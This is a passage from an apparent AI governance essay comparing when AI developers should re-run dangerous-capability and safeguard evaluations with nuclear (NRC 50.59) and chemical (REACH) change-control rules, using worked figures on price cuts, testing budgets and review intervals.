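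A developer could use the same method for capability. If its threshold is a 20% success rate, a model at 2% has 18 points of margin, and the developer could ignore a predicted gain of up to 1.8 points. For a model at 15%, the developer could ignore only 0.5 points. The predicted gain of 0.7 points from a fivefold price cut on a nearly flat curve would then be minimal for the weaker model but not for the stronger one.

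The nuclear rule is less effective against a long series of small changes, because operators measure each one against the plant as it stands at the time. In principle, seven separate changes that each used 10% of the remaining margin could raise the dose in the example from 4 to 4.52 rem without approval, although a single change from 4 to 4.5 rem would need approval. More changes of this size would bring the dose closer to the limit but never past it.

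A fixed tested budget avoids this problem because the point of comparison moves only when the developer runs a larger test. Five successive cuts of 20% would lower a price of $10 per million tokens to $3.28. An attacker with $1,000 could then buy 305 million tokens instead of 100 million, and the calculation would include the whole increase. A fixed budget also helps when several developers undercut one another, because each compares its own price with its own test. Any developer whose test no longer covers what its customers can buy should test again.

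In 2026 the NRC proposed loosening 50.59, as Patel (2026) reported in July in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that a change only minimally increases the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of failures. It would also let them change their methods of analysis without approval if they had an acceptable program for validating them. The first major reactor rule completed under the same executive order was a different one, as gHale (2026) reported in late October in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*. A similar allowance for AI would let developers rely on forecasts from short runs, but no forecasting method has yet proved accurate enough to justify this for a new model.

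The comparison with nuclear plants has other limits. An operator decides what to change in its own plant, while outsiders can write a new scaffold for a model or host an open-weight one without asking the developer. The operator also starts from a safety analysis that the regulator has reviewed and dose limits set by regulation, while AI developers mostly write their own thresholds, many of which contain no numbers. People attacking an AI model also look for whatever the last test left out, whereas accidents don't adapt to a plant's defenses.

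### Testing before or after the change

Under REACH, a company can keep producing a chemical while it gathers the additional data, whereas under 50.59, an operator has to wait for approval if a change meets any of the criteria. This difference matters for AI because delaying a price cut also delays its benefits for ordinary customers and defenders. If customers buy a trillion tokens a month, delaying a cut from $10 to $2 per million tokens by one month would cost them $8 million, far more than the $50,000 test in the worked example.

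The developer can usually avoid the delay because it knows about its own price cuts in advance. All 50 attempts can run at the same time if enough chips are available. At 500 tokens a second, each would take at most 12 days to reach 500 million tokens. A developer that starts the evaluation when it begins planning the cut could have the results before the new price takes effect.

A developer that needs to match a competitor's price immediately could offer the lower price with a temporary spending cap on unverified accounts. In the worked example, a cap of $200 at the new price would limit each account to 100 million tokens, the budget the developer had already tested. An attacker could split a long task among several accounts, so the cap would work only if opening new accounts was difficult. Verified customers could get the lower price without the cap from the first day.

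A developer has more reason to test before making a change when the last evaluation put the model close to a threshold, or when the change would be hard to reverse. Raising a price again or restoring a rate limit is unpopular but possible. The developer of an open-weight model often has no choice, because it can't make outside hosts wait for a test.

### Fixed intervals and event-based triggers

Event-based triggers work only if someone notices the event. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' safety policies, gave one policy a score of 10% for evaluation frequency, partly because its repeat tests depended on noticing a jump in capability. According to the assessment, the jump may already be too large for the company's protections by the time the company notices it. Tests at frequent, regular intervals would not depend on noticing a jump.

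A price cut is easier for a developer to notice than a jump in capability, because the developer decides on the cut and can do the calculation beforehand. Scaffolds built by outsiders are harder to track. If they appear at random times, a review every six months would find them an average of three months after they appear, and six months at most.

The interval between evaluations also determines how much margin the original test needs. If the price available to attackers falls 13-fold a year, a test that has to last three months needs about twice the budget attackers can afford now, and one that has to last six months needs 3.6 times that budget. These figures assume a steady decline. A sudden fivefold price cut would immediately exceed even the six-month margin, so a schedule alone is not enough.

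Both precedents combine the two approaches. Nuclear operators evaluate each change when they make it and report to the NRC at least every 24 months. Chemical companies must respond to particular events and also keep track of relevant information. Under the European Commission's rules, information counts as new if a company could reasonably be expected to know about it, so it can't avoid an update by failing to look.

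For AI, the developer could do a paper check before each change it controls and at regular intervals for changes made by others. Anthropic found that a three-month testing schedule crowded out better methods, which is a reason to require new runs only when the paper check shows a gap. Safeguards are the exception, because attackers keep finding new ways around them and each attempt is short and cheap. Clymer and colleagues' permanent red team suits that problem better than a schedule or a list of events. If each member has a fixed budget to spend at customer prices, a price cut automatically gives the red team the same extra attempts as the attackers.
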